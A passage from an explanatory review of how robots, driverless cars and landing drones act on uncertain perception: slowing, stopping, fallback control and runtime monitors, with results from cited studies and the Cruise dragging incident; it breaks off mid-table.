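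Wang and colleagues also ran 30 trials with a four-legged robot in two indoor scenes. The robot searched for a chair while avoiding obstacles such as toys, comic books and superhero figures, and a detector served as the expert, with a delay of less than half a second. The most likely label was correct for 58.1% of obstacles, and the prediction sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time, very close to the intended rate. Yet the robot found its targets in only 14 trials and entered a safety zone in five. A prediction set can contain the true label at most steps but omit it at the step where the robot passes too close, and including the label doesn't help if the robot fails to detect the obstacle. Besides being small, the experiment had no comparison trials using the most likely label or uniform margins, so it can't show whether calibration made the real robot any safer.

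## What should an agent do when it is unsure, and is stopping safe?

When a robot's labels are uncertain, it can keep a wider distance, rely on another sensor, slow down, look again, ask a person or stop. These responses range from using a little extra computation to abandoning the journey, so it makes sense to use the least disruptive one that removes enough of the risk.

### Relying on another sensor

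The least disruptive response leaves the robot's movements unchanged. Many vehicles combine camera images with lidar, but a combined system can do worse than lidar alone when the camera fails. In *UP-Fuse*, Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026) train a small network to estimate how far to trust each part of the camera image. During training, they damage an image, for example by darkening it or blanking out a camera, and measure the distance *d* between its features and those of the original. The network learns to predict *d* from the damaged image alone. In use, the system multiplies the camera features by exp(−*d*) before adding them to the lidar features. The camera features keep their full weight when *d* is 0, but only 5% of it when *d* is 3.

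The table gives each system's panoptic quality, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how well the system assigns labels and separates individual objects. All the combined systems were trained on examples with missing camera images.

| System | Trained on lidar only | Camera and lidar | Same system, camera removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
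| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |

Without the camera, UP-Fuse scored 1.2 points below its lidar-only version, while the other systems scored 4.2 to 5.0 points below theirs. However, UP-Fuse beat IAL by only 1.3 points, and IAL's lidar-only version beat them both. Switching to a good lidar-only network may therefore work better if the camera fails completely. Weighting is more useful when the images are poor but still have some value. After training on daytime scenes, UP-Fuse scored 0.1 points above its lidar-only version on 15 night scenes, while the other systems scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below theirs.

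These tests measured segmentation, not driving. UP-Fuse has no equivalent check on the lidar, so it does not reduce the lidar's influence when the lidar returns ghost objects or misses real ones.

### Planning around doubt and slowing down

The next least disruptive response is to take a detour or slow down. Römer and colleagues' robot arm does both. Its planner averages the predictions of an ensemble of networks to estimate how likely each point in space is to be occupied. It then checks random points in the space the moving arm would take up, and accepts a path only if each of them has at least a 95% chance of being free. If four of five networks are certain a point is free and the fifth gives a 30% probability that it is part of a hand, the average is 6%, which is above the 5% limit, so the arm goes around. This matters in practice because in some situations only some of the team's networks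 detected parts of the hand.

The arm's speed depends on how far it is from doubtful space. From tracking tests, Römer and colleagues estimate that the arm strays up to 1 centimetre from its planned path at its top speed of 0.2 metres a second, and proportionally less when it moves more slowly. The planner therefore limits the speed to

maximum speed = 0.2 m/s × (distance to the nearest doubtful point / 1 cm)

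up to the top speed. At 5 millimetres from doubtful space, the arm may move at 0.1 metres a second.

Like coverage for single map cells, the 95% applies to each point at each moment, not to the whole movement. It also depends on the network's calibration, which the paper measures but doesn't guarantee. In simulated scenes with eight obstacles, the planner found lower-cost paths than three methods that describe each obstacle by a simple shape and an uncertain position. The paper also reports successful runs with the real arm around different people's hands in varying light, but it gives no number of trials and no comparison with an arm that ignored uncertainty, so the safety result is only a demonstration. The planner also doesn't predict how a hand will move.

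Two tables give different calibration figures for what seems to be the same ensemble. One gives a log loss of 0.234 and a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.0114, while the other gives a log loss of 0.114 and a Brier score of 0.0234. One table appears to have the labels of the two measures swapped and needs correcting. The comparisons within each table still hold, because lower is better on both measures.

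A vehicle can also slow down because it doesn't recognise the road layout. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes a driverless racing car that does this. Its random-set network classifies the track ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right, rather than segmenting the image. Such a network can assign probability to a group of labels as well as to a single label. For example, it might give 0.6 to "medium or hard left" and 0.4 to "hard left". Splitting the 0.6 equally between the two labels gives 0.3 for a medium left and 0.7 for a hard left, an entropy of 0.88 bits. The controller lowers the requested speed when the entropy is high.

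The random-set network classified 75.5% of 184 test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network (14 fewer images) and 56.5% for a Bayesian one. Its entropy, which could reach 2.81 bits, averaged 0.61 when it correctly recognised a straight and 2.45 when it mistook a hard right for a medium right, so its uncertainty was high for at least some of the mistakes that matter. Manchingal and colleagues put the network into the car's software and report that the car kept its speed when uncertainty was low and slowed when it was high. The accuracy figures come from still images, so they can't show how often slowing down would keep a car on the track.

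Slowing down is effective because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that needs 29 metres to stop from 20 metres a second needs only 7 metres from 10 metres a second. Slowing down also gives the network more frames before the car reaches the doubtful object.

Sometimes the label is clear but the robot's motion is uncertain. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, use labelled images to estimate how far a robot may end up from its predicted position. They set a separate conformal threshold for each kind of situation, so a planner can account for fast driving on ice being less predictable than slow driving on asphalt when it chooses a route. The calibration data come from other places that look similar. They tested the method only in simulation.

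### Looking again, moving an object or asking

Looking again usually takes extra time, but it can also save time. *SemSafe-3DGS* (Mollaei Khass, Cosse and Motee, 2026) describes a controller that points the robot's camera at poorly mapped areas along its planned route, as long as this doesn't conflict with avoiding collisions. In a simulated interior, the robot reached its goal in 74 seconds, compared with 103 seconds for a version without this feature. The two paths were almost equally long, but with a better map the robot needed less caution and could drive faster. The uncertainty concerned the positions and shapes of surfaces, not their labels. The paper also reports a single 38-second run on a real robot without a safety violation, but this too is only a demonstration.

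A new viewpoint doesn't always settle the matter. Two boxes pressed together can look like one from every side, but a push will separate them. Fang, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2024), in *Embodied Uncertainty-Aware Object Segmentation*, use a real robot arm to do this. The task is to separate individual objects, not to name them. Their system works as follows:

- It asks a segmentation model for the object at many different points in the image. If the answers disagree, it keeps several possible ways of dividing that area into objects.
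- It simulates possible pushes under each of these divisions, and chooses the push whose results would differ most between them.
- After the push, it checks which of the supposed objects moved as one rigid piece, and updates its confidence in each division.

In 20 scenes, three chosen pushes raised the average segmentation score from 78.2 to 86.5 out of 100, a gain of 8.3 points. Random pushes, with the same update method, gained 3.5. Each gain has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the evidence that chosen pushes beat random ones is suggestive but not strong. When Fang and colleagues segmented only the latest image, the score didn't improve, so the robot benefited from watching how objects moved rather than from spreading them out. The third chosen push added nothing to the average score, so two would have been enough.

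Pushing is suitable for blocks and boxes on a table but not for people, and it can knock over a glass that the robot hasn't recognised.

Asking a person for help takes up their attention and makes the robot wait. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reviewed human reaction times in an analysis that the driverless taxi company Cruise (2024) released after an accident. Exponent found that most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard directly ahead, and take about two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. A car at 20 metres a second covers 30 metres in 1.5 seconds and 60 metres in three. A remote helper would probably need longer than a driver who is already watching the road. Asking is therefore useful for a fast vehicle only after it has slowed or stopped. A delivery robot can wait on the pavement for an answer.

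Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone criticise earlier systems for assuming that handing control to a human is always safe. The operator in Tempe, who was looking at her phone, is a counterexample. CoSMO's tests don't measure how well people would perform as the expert, because the simulator or a detector filled that role.

### When is a stop worth its cost?

The rule of stopping above a 0.1% risk, when a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, comes from comparing average costs. Let a stop cost 1 unit and a collision 1,000, and assume that stopping always prevents the collision. If *p* is the probability of a collision when the robot carries on, then carrying on costs 1,000*p* on average and stopping costs 1. Stopping is better when

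1,000*p* > 1, or *p* > 0.001

In general, an agent should stop when the probability of a collision exceeds the harm of stopping divided by the harm of a collision. Römer and colleagues' 5% limit would therefore suit cases where hitting something is 20 times as bad as avoiding it. That may be reasonable for a robot arm that might brush a hand at low speed, but not for a car.

This formula uses the probability of a collision, not the probability of a "person" label. If there is a 2% chance that a shape at the kerb is a person and a 5% chance that such a person would step into the road, the probability of a collision is 0.1%.

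A cheaper response changes the threshold. Suppose that slowing down costs 0.05 units and removes three-quarters of the risk:

| Action | Average cost | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000*p* | Below 0.0067% |
| Slow down | 0.05 + 250*p* | 0.0067% to 0.38% |
| Stop | 1 | Above 0.38% |

The robot now stops only at a probability almost four times as high as before, but it starts reacting at a much lower one. Stopping may also be risky. If there is a 1% chance that another vehicle hits the stopped robot from behind, with a loss of 200 units, the expected loss from stopping is 3 units instead of 1, and the threshold for stopping rises to about 1.2%.

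All these thresholds depend on very small probabilities being accurate. With two labels, softmax gives "person" a probability of 0.1% when its score is 6.9 below that of "road". Dividing the scores by a temperature of 1.5 reduces the difference to 4.6 and raises the probability to 1%. The winning label's confidence falls only from 99.9% to 99%, which would look like a minor change in a calibration test, but the estimated risk to someone directly in the robot's path becomes ten times as high.

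A few thousand test cases are too few to check such small probabilities precisely. If hazards really occur in 0.1% of cases, there is only a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000 independent cases. A team that found none could be fairly confident that the true rate was lower. But 3,000 cases would contain about three hazards if a network's estimate of 0.1% is exactly right, and about six if the true rate is 0.2%. Chance could easily account for that difference, so telling the two rates apart would take many thousands of separate encounters.

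### A false alarm every 100 seconds

At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame produces one false alarm every 100 seconds on average, or 36 an hour and 288 in an eight-hour shift. If the robot meets one real hazard an hour and always detects it, 36 of every 37 alarms are false. To have only one false alarm per shift, the rate would have to be about 1 in 288,000 frames.

Engineers can reduce false alarms with a persistence filter, which raises an alarm only if the warning lasts for several frames, such as three in a row. If false alarms in different frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the robot would have a false alarm about once every three years.

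In practice, false alarms aren't independent, because a shadow that causes one is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame. The average one then lasts five frames, so at the same overall rate a new one begins every 500 seconds. Of these, 64% last at least three frames and pass the filter. The robot therefore has a false alarm about every 13 minutes, compared with every 100 seconds without the filter and every three years if false alarms were independent.

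The filter also delays real alarms. Waiting for the third frame adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres a second travels 4 metres. A ten-frame filter adds 0.9 seconds and 18 metres. The delay is longer if the network detects a hazard only intermittently. If it raises a warning in half the frames, at random, it needs 14 frames on average to produce three warnings in a row. Accepting any three warnings in the last five frames shortens this delay but lets more false alarms through.

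Uber's one-second pause in Tempe had much the same purpose as a persistence filter, and the same drawback. A vehicle can avoid some of the harm by slowing gently at the first warning, which causes little disruption if the warning is false, and braking hard only if the warning continues or the hazard is already close.

### Keeping a way out

Even a correct alarm can lead to a dangerous response, such as a drone landing immediately when its vision fails above a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) proposes a controller that always has a safe response ready.

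Engineers first define a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without the information its network normally supplies. For a delivery drone, this could be standing on the ground away from the road. For a drone about to land by sight, it could be flying high enough to climb away. The robot also needs a few measurements that don't depend on the network, such as its speed.

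At every step, the controller makes two plans that must begin with the same command. One continues the task. The other is a backup that must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps using only the reliable measurements, for any wind up to an assumed limit and any perception error the engineers have decided to tolerate. Because the plans share their first command, the robot is still on a valid backup path after carrying it out, and only has to continue along that path if the alarm sounds.

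In a simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where landing was forbidden. It slowed down on the near side until its controller found a backup plan that ended on the far side, then crossed. A comparison controller looked for a backup plan only after its vision had failed, and landed in the forbidden strip. The simulation used a simplified drone and an alarm that was always right.

A real alarm makes mistakes, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate it with conformal prediction. They record trial runs and collect the alarm's anomaly score at the first moment in each run when the perception error exceeds the tolerated limit. They then set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of these failures. With 49 recorded failures and a 10% setting, for example, the alarm sounds when a new score is higher than at least five of the 49. The guaranteed limit on missed failures is 12%, because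 the small sample adds 1/50 to the 10%. They use only one moment from each run because successive frames are not independent.

The complete system was tested on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Its network estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline, rather than segmenting images, and was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. In the tests, rain, snow or darkness could make the estimates unreliable. A second network supplied the anomaly score. It was trained to compress and rebuild clear-morning images, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and its fallback was to brake to a halt.

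Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. With a total risk limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the permitted area. In more than 80% of the runs in which it stopped, it would otherwise have left that area. Even at a limit of 5%, the alarm almost never sounded in runs without a perception failure, so most of the unnecessary stops followed perception failures that would have been harmless.

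This is stronger evidence than a demonstration, because it tests the alarm and the response together and compares the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. But the guarantee, like other conformal guarantees, weakens under distribution shift. A useful alarm with a 0.1% risk limit would need at least 1,000 recorded perception failures. The method also doesn't let the aircraft resume its journey after an alarm, so a false alarm every 100 seconds would make it useless.

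The guarantee also covers only the dangers the engineers specified. In this test, "safe" meant staying near the centreline, so an aircraft stopped on the runway counted as safe even if another might be about to land. To use the method with segmentation, engineers would first have to decide which label errors the robot can tolerate. They might require, for instance, that the map never omit an obstacle within braking distance. They would then need recordings of runs in which the network broke that rule.

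### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by Exponent attached. The law firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors (Smith, 2024). The firm mainly investigated what Cruise had told regulators, and the published version of Exponent's analysis leaves out many technical details. Exponent concluded that it could not attribute the accident to a single root cause.

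The taxi detected the woman by lidar and correctly classified her as a pedestrian about 38 seconds before hitting her. The critical errors came later. According to Fortune (2024) and Cruise's own statement, the taxi stopped but wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision, which led it to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's analysis: the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Without these errors, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

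Cruise designed the pull-over to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" away from moving traffic. This is often sensible, since a car standing in a traffic lane is itself a hazard. The company also had a scale of responses to faults in the car's own systems:

| Level | What has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something minor | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A safety system, but the car can still drive | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
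| 3 | Enough to put normal driving at risk | Pull over at a safe place |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slow gradually and steer away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The less the car can still do, the sooner it stops and the less choice it has about where. But this scale covers only malfunctions that the car detects, not mistakes about where a person is, which a car with working equipment can still make. Exponent found that the taxi was not at any of these levels immediately before the accident.

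The accident also shows why a recovery set isn't enough without a safe way to reach it. The side of the road may well have been a safer place for the taxi to stand than the lane. But to get there, the taxi relied on its estimates of the woman's location and the point of impact, and those estimates were wrong. Sinha and colleagues' method would require a backup that works without the unreliable information. Immediately after a collision with a person, staying still is the obvious candidate.

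The published findings don't establish whether the taxi's software had any measure of doubt about the woman's location, so we can't tell from them whether better uncertainty estimates would have prevented the dragging. A simpler rule might have been enough, under which the car stays still after any contact with a person until someone has checked underneath it. On a city street at low speed, that would usually just block a lane and delay traffic. On a fast road, staying still could expose the pedestrian and the passengers to a second collision, so the car would also need to warn approaching traffic and call for help at once.

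## Does rejecting uncertain ground make landings safer?

Unlike a car, which can't avoid the stretch of road in front of it, a drone that has to land can usually reject a place it is unsure about and use another. Landing is therefore a good test of whether acting on uncertainty estimates makes a machine safer. If the estimates are useful, rejecting uncertain ground should remove a larger share of the dangerous ground than of the safe ground, and leave enough safe ground to land on.

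A typical system works in four steps:

- A network labels each pixel with a kind of ground, or directly as "safe" or "unsafe".
- The system calculates each pixel's uncertainty and removes the pixels above a threshold.
- It searches the remaining ground for a patch that is large enough for the craft and a margin.
- It checks that patch again before landing, for example with a sharper image or from lower down.

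Removing a few pixels can eliminate a lot of landing space, because a landing patch must have no gaps. Suppose a drone needs a clear circle 3 metres in radius. A square lawn 10 metres wide has room for a circle 5 metres in radius. If the filter removes one pixel at the centre, the largest remaining circle has a radius of 2.9 metres, which is too small for the drone to land.

### Checking only the candidates

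Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, consider a 7-kilogram drone that carries defibrillators across a city at a height of 120 metres. If it fell freely, it would hit the ground at about 48 metres a second. A parachute makes a direct hit on a pedestrian much less dangerous, but a drone landing on a busy road can still cause a crash that kills several people. They therefore plan for the drone to find an area away from roads, fly there and open its parachute.

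Their network, MSDnet, learned from city photographs taken by drones, with eight labels. A monitor then runs the network ten times with Monte Carlo dropout. For "road" and the two car labels, it calculates the average probability μ and the standard deviation σ, and accepts a pixel only if

μ + 3σ ≤ 0.125

for each of them. The limit is one in eight, the probability that a random guess would give each label. A pixel with an average of 0.05 for "road" passes if the standard deviation is 0.02, which gives 0.11, but fails if it is 0.03, which gives 0.14.

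On a workstation graphics processor, the monitor took over a minute to process a full image but less than five seconds for a patch of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The ordinary network therefore proposes a zone from the whole image, and the monitor checks only that zone. The monitor can't recover a good zone that the network missed, but such a miss only leaves the drone with one fewer place to land.

The 2021 results consist of a few example images, with no error rates. In a photograph taken at sunset, MSDnet missed large areas of road, and the monitor flagged much of the missed road. Guerin and colleagues also report that the monitor missed many regions containing roads.

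### The simplest monitor won

The same team measured the benefit in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), using 70 images from places absent from the training data. They repeated the test with five artificial problems, including fog and motion blur. To save time, the system first segments a reduced version of the image. It rules out any place with a road, car or building inside the safety radius, then ranks the rest. It doesn't rule out places with people, because the drone descends by parachute.

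They tested three monitors, with the second and third built on top of the first:

- **Full-resolution check:** the network segments the candidate patch again, using the original sharp image.
- **Class hierarchy:** the monitor groups labels by danger. If "tree" and "person" both have a probability above 0.25, the pixel passes, because both belong to the permitted group. If the two labels are "tree" and "road", it fails.
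- **Monte Carlo dropout:** the monitor again uses the average plus three standard deviations from ten runs.

To measure the effect on the landing, they gave each place a hazard score of 1 if it contains any road, car or building, and at most 0.5 otherwise. The safety gain is how much a monitor lowers the score of the place the drone finally chooses. The printed formula subtracts in the wrong order, which would make improvements negative. The first four columns of figures are for undamaged images, and the last averages the gain over all six conditions.

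| Monitor | Unsafe zones rejected | Good zones rejected | Added time per image | Safety gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution check | 81.6% | 10.5% | 2.1 s | 0.144 | 0.106 |
| With hierarchy | 89.6% | 18.7% | 2.5 s | 0.122 | 0.084 |
| With dropout | 81.6% | 10.7% | 34.5 s | 0.148 | 0.105 |
| With both | 91.2% | 20.9% | 36.4 s | 0.132 | 0.077 |

The full-resolution check on its own was the best choice. Adding dropout raised the gain on undamaged images by 0.004, which would make fewer than one hazardous landing safe in 70 images. It also added 32 seconds per image, more than a quarter of the time left for a drone with two minutes of battery. Guerin and colleagues suggest that dropout helped so little because MSDnet has only two dropout layers.

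The hierarchy rejected more unsafe zones than the full-resolution check, but the drone's final choices were slightly worse on average. The table's rates and the reported precision imply that about 36% of the candidate zones were unsafe. Of the zones that passed, about 10% were unsafe with the full-resolution check and 7% with the hierarchy. But the hierarchy rejected nearly twice as many good zones. When every zone fails, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is, possibly above a road. The hierarchy improved the final choice only on overexposed images.

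Most of the benefit came from ordinary segmentation. Compared with opening the parachute at once, choosing a landing zone without a monitor lowered the hazard score by 0.502, and adding the full-resolution check lowered it by a further 0.144. In fog, the check caught only 66% of the unsafe zones, and almost a third of the zones it passed were unsafe. The tests used photographs, and no drone flew to the chosen zones.

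Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed reporting three quantities for any monitor: how much safety it adds, how much hazard remains and how much it reduces availability. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply these to a network that draws a box around the runway as an aircraft lands. They run three monitors in sequence. The first checks the aircraft's position and angle, the second checks basic properties of the image such as brightness, and the third looks for unusual values inside the network. Each can catch faults that the others miss, but the false rejections add up. If each monitor independently rejected 5% of the good images, the three together would reject about 14%.

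### Simulated Mars terrain

Tomita, Skinner and Ho (2021), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Segmentation for Autonomous Safe Planetary Landing*, varied the uncertainty threshold and the sensor quality. They simulated lidar scans of real Mars terrain data from 500 metres up to produce 1,000 height maps, each 100 by 100 metres. They trained a network on 800 of these maps to label each point "safe" or "unsafe", and tested it on 100. The correct labels came from running a copy of a NASA algorithm on noise-free maps. The algorithm calculates the slope and roughness a lander would meet at each point.

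The network made eight dropout passes, and the system discarded points whose entropy was above the average for a separate validation set. Tomita and colleagues explain that if the threshold were the current map's own average, some points would always pass, however bad the scan was.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is precision, the share of points labelled "safe" that really were safe. The second is sensitivity, the share of all safe points that the method found.

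| Sensor noise | NASA algorithm | Network, no filter | Network, uncertain points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 cm | 98.0% / 75.1% | 66.4% / 94.9% | 94.9% / 71.8% |
| 3 cm | 98.0% / 48.5% | 63.3% / 95.1% | 92.3% / 73.8% |
| 7 cm | 97.2% / 0.4% | 63.2% / 92.8% | 90.9% / 59.3% |

Without the filter, more than a third of the ground that the network labeled safe was unsafe. Removing uncertain points, which made up 36% to 42% of the map, cut that share to between 5% and 9%. With a good sensor, the NASA algorithm still beat the filtered network on both measures. The network did better as sensor noise grew and the NASA algorithm rejected nearly everything.

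Stricter thresholds made the accepted ground safer but left less of it to land on. At 3 centimetres of noise, lowering the threshold from the average validation uncertainty to the median cut the unsafe share of the accepted ground from 7.7% to 2.2%, but the system then found only 55% of the safe ground, down from 74%. At the 40th percentile, about 1% of the accepted ground was unsafe and the system found 44% of the safe ground. With 7 centimetres of noise, the 40th percentile threshold kept the unsafe share to 2.2% and found 27% of the safe ground, while the NASA algorithm found almost none. Mission planners would have to choose a threshold before knowing how noisy the sensor would be.

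### Photographs of an asteroid

The trade was much less favourable on real images. Driver and colleagues used photographs of the asteroid Bennu from NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission, which collected a sample there. They derived the correct labels from detailed terrain models, assuming a lander 35 centimetres across. In the first test, they trained the network on three candidate sites and tested it on a fourth, Sandpiper. In the second, they tested two networks on 42 images from the descent to the Nightingale site. Only one of them had trained on earlier images of Nightingale.

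| Test | Precision before filter | Precision after | Safe ground found before | Safe ground found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandpiper | 60.7% | 77.0% | 67.2% | 20.1% |
| Descent, site in training data | 49.0% | 61.4% | 61.2% | 26.6% |
| Descent, site not in training data | 50.1% | 65.1% | 42.2% | 2.9% |

At Sandpiper, the filter discarded most of the safe ground, and 23% of what it accepted as safe was unsafe. In the last test, it kept less than 3% of the safe ground, and more than a third of what it accepted was unsafe. High uncertainty was appropriate for an unfamiliar site, but a spacecraft relying on the network might have had nowhere to land.

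The paper's conclusion mentions accuracy above 80% and precision above 85%, but no single test achieved both. The precision figure comes from an easier version of the Sandpiper test that ignored slopes, and accuracy on that version was 73.8%. The accuracy figures also exclude every pixel the filter rejected.

Other work on planetary landing estimates uncertainty in the terrain's height instead of its label. *Optimizing Terrain Mapping and Landing Site Detection for Autonomous UAVs* (Proença, Delaune and Brockers, 2022) does this for future Mars rotorcraft, and *A Stochastic Approach to Terrain Maps for Safe Lunar Landing* (2025) does it for the Moon. A height map with error estimates can show that a slope might be too steep, even if no network has learned to recognise that kind of terrain.

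### Newer systems and flight tests

Recent drone systems often gather evidence over many images instead of removing uncertain pixels from a single image. *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) combines signs of flatness, slope and obstacles from successive frames and rejects patches that are too small for the drone. The system was tested in a laboratory and a simulator.

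The most extensive flight tests covered here are in *SafeLand* (Gross, Greiner and colleagues, 2026). The drone carries a downward-facing camera and a height sensor, and a network sorts the ground into 20 classes. The system combines successive images into a map and looks for grass or gravel with a clear radius of at least 3 metres. It has no uncertainty threshold but is deliberately biased towards detecting people. If the network labels a spot "person", the system treats that label as certain and blocks the spot until the network gives it another label.

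The drone keeps checking its chosen spot as it descends. If the spot becomes unsafe, it climbs back to 15 metres or higher and picks another. Below 5 metres, it checks only for moving obstacles, and if one appears, it waits five seconds before giving up on the spot. At 2 metres, it commits to landing and stops checking, partly because the network had few training images taken from that height.

Gross and colleagues flew 60 landings in industrial, urban and rural areas, from heights of 25 to 100 metres. Up to three people deliberately got in the way.

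| Outcome | Flights |
|---|---|
| Landed successfully | 57 |
| Aborted safely after a communication fault | 3 |
| Landing delayed by a person who wasn't there | 2 |
| Person in the landing zone missed | 0 |

The two delayed flights landed once later images indicated that the spot was safe. A further 200 simulated landings had no failures, but the simulator supplied perfect labels, so those runs tested only the landing decisions.

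These flights are much better evidence than still photographs, because the whole system had to work together. Gross and colleagues didn't fly a version without the cautious map, so the flights don't show how much it contributed. They also don't report how many times people entered the landing zone. The drone commits to landing for the last 2 metres of its descent, and someone walking at 1.4 metres a second could get from the edge of the clear circle to its centre in just over two seconds. If the drone takes longer than that to descend, it could land on them.

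### When no patch passes and the battery is running out

A drone with plenty of battery can keep searching. Gross and colleagues' drone stays on its current heading until it finds a landing spot, and it stores the locations of good spots it has passed. In the 2021 design by Guerin and colleagues, the system tries again if it safely can, and otherwise stops the motors and opens the parachute. Hovering can serve as a recovery set only while the battery lasts. A spacecraft descending on rockets has even less time, because every detour uses fuel.

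A system can choose the least dangerous place available instead of rejecting every place that fails a safety test. In *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments*, De la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues (2025) give each type of surface or object a risk from 0 for grass to 4 for people and vehicles. Their system then looks for a nearby place with low risk. It keeps the highest risk recorded at each point, so a road still counts as dangerous after the cars have passed. They report that over 90% of landings succeeded in tests where a simulated drone moved through recorded video of real cities.

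This memory protects against missed hazards, but it also preserves false alarms. If the network wrongly marked a safe point as dangerous in 1% of images, independently each time, the point would have a 63% chance of being wrongly marked at least once in 100 images. A system with a fixed risk limit could run out of acceptable ground, while one that picks the lowest-risk site would still choose somewhere to land, though perhaps not the best place.

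How long to keep searching depends on the alternatives. Suppose that opening the parachute immediately carries a 10% risk of a serious accident, and that the best zone the filter has rejected carries a 3% risk. Another search has an even chance of finding a zone with a 1% risk. If the battery lasts, searching again leads to an average risk of 2%, because the drone can still return to the 3% zone. If *q* is the chance that the battery fails first and forces a parachute landing, the risk of searching again is

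10% × *q* + 2% × (1 − *q*)

This is below 3% only when *q* is less than 12.5%. Above that, the drone should land in the 3% zone, even though the filter rejected it. A system that records only whether each zone passed or failed can't make that choice, so it would open the parachute at more than three times the risk.

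## Is the evidence strong enough to protect people?

A drone can weigh a 3% risk against a 10% risk only if somebody has measured both in conditions like those it flies in. The basic test of an uncertainty signal is to run the same agent with and without it, keeping the network, planner, speed limits and locations the same. Not every navigation study keeps everything else fixed. For example, CoSMO's comparison of obstacle shapes with labels also changed the obstacle detector.

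Even a well-controlled test can overstate the benefit of an uncertainty signal, because almost anything that slows a robot down will reduce collisions. Suppose a delivery robot hits something on 4% of its trips. With an uncertainty signal, it slows down for part of each trip, and the rate falls to 3%. A second robot has no signal but drives slightly slower all the time, so its trips take as long as those of the robot with the signal. It hits something on 3.1% of trips. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from lower speed, and using the signal to choose when to slow down added only 0.1 percentage points.

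A convincing test includes an equally cautious robot that doesn't use the uncertainty signal. For a planner that widens its margins when in doubt, this control keeps one wide margin around everything. That fixed margin led to slightly fewer collisions than CoSMO's calibrated sets. A stricter control replays the uncertainty recorded on a different trip, so the robot slows down as often as before but at moments unrelated to what is in front of it. If the robot does just as well with the replayed signal, the original signal contains no useful information about danger.

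### Harm prevented, harm remaining and work lost

The three measures that Guerin and colleagues proposed for monitors put such comparisons into numbers. Each is an average over the test cases:

- **Safety gain:** harm without the monitor, minus harm with it.
- **Residual hazard:** harm with the monitor, minus harm with perfect perception.
- **Availability cost:** useful work without the monitor, minus useful work with it.

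The first two add up to all the harm that perception errors cause in the unmonitored system. The result depends heavily on what counts as harm, as Guerin and colleagues demonstrated in a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its object detector finds a person in the danger zone ahead. A monitor also stops the car if the image loses contrast or the detections change implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran 53 simulations with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise, and scored the monitor in two ways:

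| What counts as harm | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector error in a frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors with little loss of availability when scored frame by frame. When scored by collisions, it prevented only about four out of eight, and availability fell by 80%. Each run lasted 220 frames and a single alarm ended the drive, so even rare false alarms greatly reduced availability. A car that could start again would have lost less. However, the simulated car stopped instantly, which makes the monitor's results look better than they would with realistic braking.

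This monitor looks even worse against an equally cautious baseline. A car that stayed parked in a random 80% of the runs would lose no more driving time and would avoid 80% of the collisions on average. Eight collisions are too few for a firm conclusion, and Guerin and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the measures, not to build the best monitor. But without the availability cost, a reader would know only that the monitor had halved the accidents.

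Their drone-landing test has a similar gap. The full-resolution check removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored it on the candidate zones, but only about a third when they scored it on the zone the drone finally chose. The first score leaves out good zones that the monitor wrongly rejects.

Dario and colleagues report the same measures for their three runway monitors. They tested on 2,212 computer-generated runway images that the detector had not trained on. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of them, by a strict standard for how closely its box had to fit the runway. All figures in this table are percentages of the full set of images. The last column is the share of errors that a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

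| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Good images rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
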